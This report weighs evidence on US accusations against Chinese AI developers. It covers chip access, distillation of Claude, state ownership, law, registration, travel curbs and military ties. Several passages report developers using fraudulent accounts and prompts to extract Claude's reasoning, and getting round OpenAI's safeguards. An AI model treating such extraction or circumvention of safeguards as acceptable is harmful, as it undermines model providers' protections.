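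The claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on these chips appeared in several headlines, including Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, but Kratsios did not write that. It was also unclear in July whether using chips in Thailand broke any rule. The Commerce Department did not clarify its position on rented chips until November.

The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Moonshot did not immediately respond and that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "entirely unfounded".

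Bloomberg soon offered another account of K3's training, citing sources who said that Moonshot had used a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H200s in Alibaba's cloud. The Next Web points out that Alibaba denied the type of chip but not the deal. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so at V3's efficiency the cluster could have performed in about 33 days as much computation as Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training required. If the report is right, Moonshot could have trained a very large model without GB300s. The cluster might also be legal, since the United States had begun to consider licences for H200 sales to China in January 2026, but nobody has produced a licence.

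Bloomberg's documents describe a Moonshot contract for 32 B300 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. They seemed to support Kratsios, because the B300 is also a Blackwell chip. But Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in nor approved the financing (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a drone distributor and bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcohol. A Beijing bank lent Lingmeixin 200 million yuan and took the servers and the Moonshot contract as security.

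A bank would normally check such a contract before lending against it, which makes the documents more credible. But a drone distributor that wants a large loan has an obvious reason to claim a famous customer. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records, which is consistent with either correcting a false entry or hiding a true one.

Even if the contract is genuine, it can't confirm what Kratsios wrote. It dates from August, after both his post and the release of K3. At eight chips per server, it covers 256 chips, equivalent to roughly 600 H100s, or about 3% of the cluster that Alibaba reportedly supplied.

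The US government has not yet acted on the accusation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on the day of Kratsios's post that he was considering a trade blacklisting and sanctions. That week the Commerce Department's export bureau confirmed a formal investigation into whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were getting advanced American chips, but an official described talks about the Entity List as preliminary (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* names all seven companies that the department listed on 23 November, and Moonshot is not among them. By early December the department had neither published findings about Moonshot nor listed it, though DeepSeek's case shows that this means little.

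### Why copying makes performance a poor guide to compute

Observers often infer how much computing a developer had from how good its model is. That inference fails if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, because Anthropic had already paid for much of the computing that made those answers good. K3 could then come close to Fable without Moonshot having had the chips for a comparable effort.

Distillation can't replace pre-training. Anthropic attributes to Moonshot more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Even at a generous guess of 5,000 tokens each, they would total 115 billion tokens, or about 0.35% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Moonshot would still have needed a large cluster to teach language and general knowledge to a model of K3's size.

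Post-training needs far fewer examples than pre-training. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 examples generated with R1 were enough to make much smaller models good at reasoning. A developer with millions of Claude's answers could therefore skip a lot of expensive trial and error without changing the size of its pre-training run. Parameters and training tokens remain a reasonable basis for estimating the size of that run, but benchmark scores are a poor one.

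Moonshot could have both copied Fable and used GB300s, as Kratsios alleged, but if copying explains part of K3's performance, that performance is weaker evidence of secret chips. The same is true of the February official's claim about DeepSeek, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused DeepSeek of copying.

A State Department cable from April 2026, quoted by The Standard, claims that distilled models seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks without reproducing their full performance. Outsiders can partly test this by giving K3 problems written after Moonshot trained it. If K3 did much worse relative to Fable on those problems than on the published benchmarks, copying would be more likely. But training too heavily on well-known tests would produce the same pattern.

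### Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused four more companies in a second report on 10 September. The table combines the February figures with those in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime.

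| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused of reselling access through a shell company |

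The columns cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of growth. The February figure for DeepSeek is too small to explain much of the strength of its models, but the July figure is about 80 times as high.

Anthropic attributed the traffic by looking at who sent it and how they behaved. TechInformed reports that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic linked the Alibaba accounts through a single fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. An ordinary customer would have little reason to send that prompt from thousands of accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three generations of Qwen.

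Anthropic also claims that Moonshot secretly passed Kimi users' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. It counted nearly 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, the vast majority to its Opus models, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. This supports the general charge that Moonshot trained on Claude, but adds little support to Kratsios's specific claim about Fable. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities and gave up because its defences were harder to get round. Moonshot may have been more skilful or persistent, but Anthropic's own account suggests that Fable was a difficult target.

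OpenAI has given fewer details. It told the House committee in 2025 that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. In February 2026 it warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was still targeting it and other American laboratories. DeepSeek's best answer is in the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*, where it acknowledges that the web pages it used for pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies deliberately including such material in the last phase of pre-training. Those answers would explain some resemblance between the models, but not what OpenAI says it saw DeepSeek's employees do.

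Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that nobody had shown evidence of distillation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The objection about evidence was fair in July, but the September report has since provided some. The innovations are evidence that Moonshot has capable engineers, but they don't rule out distillation, because a company can design a new architecture and still train the model on another model's outputs.

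China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Anthropic accepts that distillation is a normal method, and American laboratories routinely use it on their own models. The dispute is about the use of fake accounts and whether there was permission. Critics note that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This may make its complaint less sympathetic, though it doesn't reduce the likelihood that the complaint is true.

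Anthropic counted exchanges with Claude, but only the accused companies know how many they used for training. Some of the traffic was probably ordinary work, since Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build training infrastructure and do research. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has used its findings to argue for tighter chip controls. No outside body has published an audit of Anthropic's logs.

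The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Anyone with access to K3 can repeat this test. The result is fairly good evidence that the training data included Claude's text, but Moonshot could have got that text from the open web, a data vendor or fake accounts, and K3's answers don't show which. DeepSeek's V3 used to call itself ChatGPT, which is ambiguous in the same way.

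The evidence makes it likely that several Chinese developers trained on Claude's outputs on a large scale. The claim that Moonshot copied Fable in particular still depends mostly on Kratsios's word.

### How to weigh undisclosed intelligence

Officials may know things they can't publish, such as the contents of intercepted messages or the name of an informant inside a company, so their accusations deserve some weight even without documents. The amount of weight depends on how readily they would make the same accusation if it were false.

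As an invented example, suppose officials would accuse a developer in 90% of cases where it had banned chips and in 30% of cases where it had none. An accusation would then be three times as likely if it were true, so someone who began at even odds that the developer had banned chips should raise the probability to 75%. Three accusations from people with independent knowledge would raise it to about 96%, or odds of 27 to 1. If all three came from the same informant, it would stay at 75%.

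Most of the accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot could share sources. The House committee took its chip figures from SemiAnalysis. The official who spoke to Reuters in February may have relied on the same people as The Information, or been one of its six sources. Kratsios may have learned about the distillation from Anthropic, whose public policy executive posted in support of his position on the same day. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert on 8 September 2026 accusing six Chinese developers of mining American models since 2024. Anthropic published its own report two days later. The agencies may have confirmed Anthropic's findings independently or repeated what Anthropic and its competitors told them.

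Officials also have policy reasons to make accusations. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that distinguishing legitimate distillation from theft could let the administration act against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models, which it supports. Kratsios drew that distinction in the post that accused Moonshot. This motive doesn't make his claim false, but it makes it more likely that he would have published it on thin evidence. In his favour, he named a chip, a country and a model, so he risks embarrassment if any of them is wrong, unlike the unnamed official who accused DeepSeek.

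Outsiders can learn very little from a company's silence. According to Tom's Hardware, China also blocks imports of Blackwell chips, to build up its own chip industry, so a developer that admitted to having them would be in trouble with both governments. A developer without any might also keep quiet, because a denial would invite questions about what chips it does have. Moonshot's denial of the B300 contract is more informative, since it is specific and others may be able to check it. The company is also preparing to publish a prospectus, so lying would be a considerable risk.

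Nvidia's denials also need careful reading. It said the companies involved in the B300 deal were not its customers and did not receive its support. That could be true even if the chips were smuggled, because smuggled chips reach the final user through someone else.

### What would settle a claim

Each of the main claims could be settled, or nearly so, by records that probably exist if the claim is true.

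| Claim | Most useful record | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek has Blackwell chips | Serial numbers of its installed chips | DeepSeek or its data centre |
| Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand | Customer contracts and usage logs | The data-centre operator |
| Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers | Payments to Lingmeixin | Both companies and their banks |
| Moonshot distilled Fable for K3 | K3's training data, or account logs checked by an outside expert | Moonshot; Anthropic |

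An invoice would show only that someone bought the chips. Nvidia could identify the first buyer by matching serial numbers to its sales records, but investigators would still have to find the chips to prove where they went. Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to reach known servers, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably would not install it.

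A guilty plea or court verdict that named the developer would be stronger evidence than any press report. Smuggling cases rarely name the developer, however, and China's data law restricts foreign investigators' access to records stored in China. The claim about Thailand is probably the easiest to check, because the data centre is outside China, its operator must have recorded who used the machines for billing, and the Commerce Department can pressure the operator by threatening its supply of chips.

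## Ownership, law and control over staff

Share registers, laws and reports about employees are better evidence than chip counts of who can tell an AI developer how to use its chips. The Chinese party-state can buy shares in a developer, demand its help with intelligence work, organise the party members on its staff, refuse it permission to offer a model to the public, and stop its researchers from travelling. The law and company records show fairly clearly what most of these powers allow, but there is much less evidence that officials have used them at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

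### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied 20 billion of that. Most outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and the partnership then bought the shares. These investors will profit if DeepSeek's value rises, but they have no vote and must hold their stakes for five years. HK01's *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權* adds that they receive financial information and can invest early in later rounds, and that DeepSeek checked who was behind each fund.

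The exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in early 2025. It invested about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. That article is a Reuters summary of a story in The Information, which Reuters could not verify. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, had its own sources for the partnership, the lock-up and the fund's direct investment, but did not mention the fund's voting rights.

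The fund had planned to lead the round but supplied only a fiftieth of the money. Either Liang turned it down or it lost interest as the price rose, and the Journal's sources don't say which. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), the reported valuation in April was $10 billion, a fifth of what investors accepted in June.

DeepSeek raised about twice as much in October, after lifting its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then higher, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

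| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL (batteries) and its chairman | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| State-linked investors | 1 billion (2%) | About 28.5 billion (27%) |

The shares of 2% and 27% come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which obtained details of the round. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場* relays its numbers, including a state-linked share of 18.8% over both rounds. The numbers are consistent with each other. The national fund's 1 billion yuan is 2% of the first round, 27% of the second is 28.5 billion, and

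(1 + 28.5) ÷ (51 + 105.5) ≈ 18.8%

This rules out a misprint, but The Information's source could still have given it wrong amounts. The company register provides a partly independent check. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that, according to the register, Tencent contributed about 9.6% of the second partnership's capital, and the state-owned operator China Mobile and a unit of the state-backed broker Citic Securities contributed about 7.7% each. Those shares are in the ratio of 10 to 8, which matches The Information's amounts of 10 billion and 8 billion yuan. DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount or the terms.

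Readers could easily take the 27% for a share of the company, but it is a share of the new money. In dollars,

27% × $15.8 billion ≈ $4.3 billion

Bloomberg puts DeepSeek's value at $86 billion and Yicai puts it at $91.7 billion. At the midpoint of about $89 billion, a stake worth $4.3 billion is 4.8% of the company. The national fund's earlier investment brings the state-linked total to about 5%.

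The total also depends on which investors count as state-linked. The chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, which both invested in the second round, have large state shareholders, but The Information seems to have counted them as technology companies. On the other hand, Citic Securities had an ordinary commercial reason to invest, because it is helping DeepSeek prepare its Shanghai listing.

State investors probably gained very few votes. According to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, DeepSeek again separated investment from voting rights for nearly every investor except the national fund, and some state investors did not invest because they would not accept this structure. Investors could negotiate almost nothing and received limited information. Liang owns 99% of the company that serves as the second partnership's managing partner.

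The register shows how much control this leaves him. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reports that his stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by 21.1% in the second round, and

81.65% ÷ 1.211 ≈ 67.4%

so the whole fall comes from the new shares, and Liang does not seem to have sold any. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles or merge it, and he has slightly more than that without the partnership. If he also votes the partnership's 17.3%, he has about 85%. The partnership agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't rule out that it gives some investors a veto.

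The national fund also invested another 1 billion yuan in the second round, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese digest of The Information's story. The register is also consistent with this. A rise of 21.1% means that the new shares make up about 17.4% of the company, slightly more than the partnership's 17.3%. The remaining shares, about 0.16% of the company, are what 1 billion yuan would have bought at the reported valuation. Over both rounds, the fund should own roughly 0.4% of DeepSeek.

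The state-linked share of the money may have risen so much because officials wanted a larger role in DeepSeek. But the rise could also reflect the difficulty of raising 105.5 billion yuan within China, where state-owned institutions control much of the capital, when DeepSeek had fewer foreign sources. In late April, government agencies told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. When officials exclude one group of investors, state-linked ones will tend to supply more of the money, even if nobody has told them to.

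### Golden shares and other small stakes

The national fund has 0.4% of the votes and Liang has 85%, so the fund can't win a vote. A small shareholder can still have influence if its rights don't depend on how many shares it owns. The clearest Chinese example is the "special management share", usually called a golden share. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes it as a stake, often of just 1%, that comes with special rights, most notably a veto over matters such as investments and executive appointments. The party proposed such shares for state-owned media companies in 2013 and later extended them to private internet companies.

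The best-documented case is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a large AI developer. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance has said it needed the arrangement for its Chinese media licences. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has also taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. The Alibaba stake that became public in 2023 was in a media business, and there is no sign that it covers Qwen.

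A director sees plans before the company carries them out and can object while they are still easy to change. The other directors will also remember that the person objecting represents the authority that grants the company's licences. That can influence their decisions without any veto, and the minutes may not record it.

The national fund's stake in DeepSeek is similar in size to a golden share, but the reported rights are weaker. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) argues that a company doing business with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with Liang and Beijing. It calls the fund's position "the only outside seat", but the rights it lists are votes and the freedom to sell, not a board seat or a veto. Because the fund owns its shares directly, it can also ask to inspect DeepSeek's accounting books, a right Chinese company law gives every shareholder in a limited company,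 however small the stake. The books should show what DeepSeek pays for chips and cloud computing, so the fund could probably learn how large DeepSeek's compute stock is, although nobody has reported that it has asked to see them.

### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. American officials often cite Article 7 as proof that no Chinese company is independent of the state.

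Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches. In 2018 Huawei sent American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law does not let the government order a manufacturer to build back doors into its equipment. On this view, the words "in accordance with the law" and Article 8's protection of companies' lawful interests set real limits. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little, because no Chinese company could realistically defeat the security services in court. If he is right, repealing Article 7 would change almost nothing, because the authorities could demand help without it.

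Clarke's argument seems the stronger one for requests about data or surveillance. It is harder to use Article 7 as evidence that the state directs AI research, because the article is about intelligence work. An agency could cite it to demand a user's chat history, and perhaps a copy of an unreleased model, but an order to start or abandon a large training run would be industrial policy, and officials have other means for that.

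No request under Article 7 to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot has been publicly confirmed. This is very weak evidence that there have been none, because the same article forbids companies to disclose them. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China, so the data is within reach of Chinese agencies. Outsiders can only infer whether those agencies have taken any.

### Party committees

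The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever three or more party members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee's formal role is to lead and take part in major decisions. In a private company, the party organisation is supposed to carry out party policy, make sure the company obeys the law, and lead the trade union, but it has no formal power to choose products or approve budgets.

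Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have party committees. DeepSeek almost certainly has enough members for a party organisation. Roughly one Chinese person in fourteen belongs to the party, and even at that rate DeepSeek's staff of about 130 in early 2025 would include an estimated nine members. There is little public information about what party members at DeepSeek do.

A case at ByteDance suggests what role such committees play. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to close a popular joke app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly the next day and promised to strengthen the party's work in the company. The committee did not issue the order, but afterwards it gave the company a way to show loyalty and presumably gave the party a better view of what went on inside.

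Local governments have found other ways to see inside companies. In 2019 the city of Hangzhou assigned officials to 100 companies, including Alibaba, and described them as go-betweens who would not interfere in the business. The party also has personal ties with founders. Cheng and Lim cite research in which only five of China's top 100 private companies had a founder or controller with no formal tie to the party-state. They name the heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com as members of national political bodies. Since R1 made DeepSeek famous, Liang has received invitations to meet China's leaders.

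Nearly all successful Chinese businesspeople have these ties, so they are a poor way to tell one company from another. Learning that a developer has a party committee should hardly change an observer's view of it. Learning that the committee had discussed a training run or blocked a release would be more informative, but no public evidence from an AI developer shows that.

### What model registration shows the state

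Registration is the power officials use most routinely. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Local officials test the model and can refuse it. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services.

A 2024 technical standard requires developers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of these must be acceptable. Developers also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it is supposed to refuse. The standard lists 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy.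 Most of them concern what the model writes, so a developer can pass without showing whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

Under Article 19 of the 2023 rules, officials carrying out an inspection can also require developers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work.

| Information | Officials | The public |
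|---|---|---|
| Name of service and company | Yes | Yes, in a published list |
| Source and amount of training data | On request | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Results of the required tests | Yes | No |
| Type and number of chips | The rules don't mention it | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Models that never leave the laboratory | No registration needed | No |

The amount of training data is the main number missing from outside estimates of the computing used to train Kimi K3. The CAC can ask Moonshot for it. With that number and the number of parameters the model uses for each token, an official could roughly estimate the size of the run in a few minutes, using the same calculation outsiders have done for V3. The Chinese government can therefore find out about how much computing a developer uses in training, at least for models that reach the public, while foreign governments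 have to guess. There is no public evidence on whether the CAC has ever made such an estimate.

The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, as the last row of the table shows, which limits what even officials learn from registration. If DeepSeek had trained a much stronger model and kept it private, it would not have needed to register the model, and the CAC might know no more about it than an outsider does. Officials would have to learn of it from an investor or a party member, or by asking directly.

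Registration gives the state a strong veto over what developers sell in China, but much less power over what they research or the weights they publish for download abroad.

### Passports, travel approvals and screened investors

Reports of travel controls at DeepSeek go back to March 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports insiders' claims that employees who worked on AI models had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel freely. Officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, were also reportedly screening potential investors before they could meet its managers. It is still unconfirmed whether DeepSeek or the government ordered the passport rule, and how many people it covered. A company afraid of losing its engineers to rivals might take their passports on its own, though that would be an extreme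 step.

That same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going. The authorities feared that travellers would leak information, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that another government would detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip.

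By May 2026, according to Bloomberg, government agencies required some people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some engineers had only had to report their plans. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which carries Bloomberg's text, explains that officials choose people for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. Those chosen include founders, researchers and executives. China has long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and the managers of state firms, but extending them to private companies is unusual.

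Some accounts of Bloomberg's report go further than the original. The Next Web writes that top researchers across the industry have to surrender their passports to their employers. Bloomberg mentions passports only in connection with state-owned companies, and describes a requirement for travel approval at private ones. An engineer who needs permission for each trip is better off than one who has no passport, at least if officials usually grant permission. Nobody has published figures on how many requests they refuse.

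In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking now also need permission to leave the country, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several people of the requirement, and officials plan to add more names to the list. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, links the requirement to new exit rules that took effect on 15 September and reportedly let the authorities stop anyone who might endanger the security of China's industry or technology from leaving. If that description is accurate, officials no longer need to present such restrictions as informal guidance.

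The reports all depend on unnamed people, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. But the reports come from several newsrooms over 18 months and describe a consistent tightening. Officials also took similar steps in the better-known case of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. After the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, the authorities demanded that Meta undo the purchase. The Financial Times reported that they also barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation. Some leading researchers therefore very likely need permission to travel, but it is unclear how many do or whether the rules cover Moonshot's staff.

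Travel controls show that the state regards these researchers as a national asset, but not that it tells them what to work on. DeepSeek's researchers seem free to change jobs within China. CIW reports that Luo Fuli, who helped build V3, left to lead Xiaomi's AI division, that Guo Daya went to ByteDance for much higher pay, and that Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent. CIW thinks DeepSeek raised money mainly to stop such departures, since a valuation lets it offer employees shares with a known price. A government that ran DeepSeek as a secret programme would probably not let rivals hire DeepSeek's best people.

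The controls make Chinese developers harder to observe. Foreign researchers learn a lot from talking to former employees and to Chinese colleagues at conferences, but people who need official permission for a family holiday have a strong reason to say nothing. The controls may also discourage Chinese researchers from coming home. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returning to China might now be a one-way journey.

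### Evidence of independence

Liang prepared to keep control of DeepSeek before anyone else invested. In April 2026 he raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to registry data in The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc* (2026). He already controlled most of the rest through a partnership. A direct stake of more than a third can block any decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. He then persuaded some of China's largest companies to invest without voting rights. Liang told investors that he would prioritise research on artificial general intelligence over short-term profit and continue to publish open models. Both aims fit government policy, but he had stated them in interviews well before the government showed much interest in DeepSeek.

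Liang's control of the votes protects him from other shareholders but not from officials. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, still controlled its financial affiliate, Ant Group, when regulators stopped Ant's share sale in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma had criticised those regulators in a speech the previous month. DeepSeek's goals are probably Liang's own for now, because he controls the votes, but he might be unable to keep them if the government objected.

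The developers also compete in ways that a central planner would be unlikely to choose. DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on V4-Pro permanent. When it released V4.1-Flash in September, the share prices of MiniMax and Z.ai fell, although the state has an interest in all three companies succeeding. However, price wars are common in Chinese industries with heavy state support. Makers of solar panels and electric cars, many with local government funding, have cut prices until much of the industry lost money. Fierce competition is therefore good evidence that no single authority coordinates the developers, but it does little to show that they operate without state help.

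Purchases of foreign chips reveal more because the companies' interests conflict with the government's import restrictions. Donald Trump claimed in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let companies buy the H200. But The Information's sources said rising prices for Nvidia's best chips were one reason DeepSeek doubled its target for the second round, which suggests that it still wanted to buy or rent them. If the reports about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips and Moonshot's rented servers are also right, both companies got round their own government's restrictions as well as America's. Officials may have quietly tolerated this, since they want strong models too. DeepSeek has also helped Huawei improve its chips, so it seems to follow the policy except when doing so would weaken its own models.

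According to the InternetUA article, which cites Gizmodo, the CAC was investigating in September 2026 whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude. Anthropic had publicly accused them of this less than two weeks earlier. If the CAC learned of the practice from Anthropic, it can't have been supervising the two developers very closely. But other parts of the government might have known, and the investigation is unconfirmed.

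Cheng and Lim's study, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), offers the broadest evidence on ownership. They examined 15 companies that the Ministry of Science and Technology named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. The average state shareholding was 6.17%, and ten of the companies had no state shareholding. Without the camera maker Hikvision, where the state held 41.6%, the average falls to 3.6%. They conclude that the state is typically an investor without control, influencing strategy through board seats and personal ties but leaving daily business to the founders.

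The finding is useful but weaker than the average suggests. A footnote in the study lists the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the insurer Ping An as controlled by state-backed shareholders, but the main text describes the state as a non-controlling shareholder in both. The study's table counts shares in the listed parent company where there is one, so a golden share in a subsidiary of Alibaba or Tencent appears as zero. The ownership data date from December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and the sample does not include DeepSeek or Moonshot.

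Cheng and Lim also argue that the government deliberately keeps its stakes small, partly so that the companies attract less suspicion abroad and partly so that they can make decisions quickly. If so, low state ownership doesn't show that a company is independent, and the rights attached to a stake are a better measure of state influence than its size.

On that measure, DeepSeek has so far given up less than iFlytek did. State-owned China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek and received a seat on its board and another on a new committee that advises on long-term strategy, large investments and research priorities. In DeepSeek's second round, China Mobile invested 8 billion yuan for about 1.3% and, as far as anyone has reported, received no vote.

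## Evidence of military use and military ties

A developer can belong almost entirely to its founder and still work for the armed forces. American officials have accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu of helping China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Alibaba and Zhipu deny this, and DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked. The disagreement is partly about how China's policy of military-civil fusion works in practice.

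### Military-civil fusion

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the policy of military-civil fusion back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping was encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the aim has been to join the military and civilian sectors, so that the army can use civilian technology and private firms can compete for defence contracts. The government has used the term less in public in recent years, but its goals seem unchanged.

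Xi Jinping has chaired a party commission on military-civil fusion since 2017. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) does much of the practical work. It regulates the technology industry, oversees seven universities that do a lot of weapons research, and houses the agency in charge of the arms industry. Local governments have set up special zones for companies that serve both civilian and military customers.

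Scholars and officials disagree about whether a company can refuse to take part. Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, argued in 2019 that any technology within reach of a Chinese company would end up with the army if officials wanted it. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security that American officials were mistaking an ambition for a working system, and that bureaucratic obstacles held the policy back.

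The procurement records fit the second view better. In two years, 3,789 organisations bid for the army's AI contracts, most of which were small. McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that does one public contract well may be invited to bid for secret ones, which pay better than civilian work, and that registered suppliers get subsidies. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a later study that also found subsidies and tax breaks for civilian firms that adapt their products. A government that relied on orders would have less need to offer companies such incentives. However, the army could use incentives for routine purchases and still compel companies to supply something it badly wanted. The best evidence would be what happened to an AI developer that refused the army, but no such case in China is public.

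### Four claims that need different evidence

People who say that a Chinese developer "works with the military" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The army uses the firm's open model | A tender, research paper or patent application that names the model | Whether the firm knew |
| The army buys from the firm | A contract or award notice that names the firm as the seller | Whether the firm adapted anything for military use |
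| The firm knowingly helps the army | Contracts for custom work, messages or support records | How much the help matters |
| The state could compel the firm | Laws, and past cases of compulsion | Whether it has done so |

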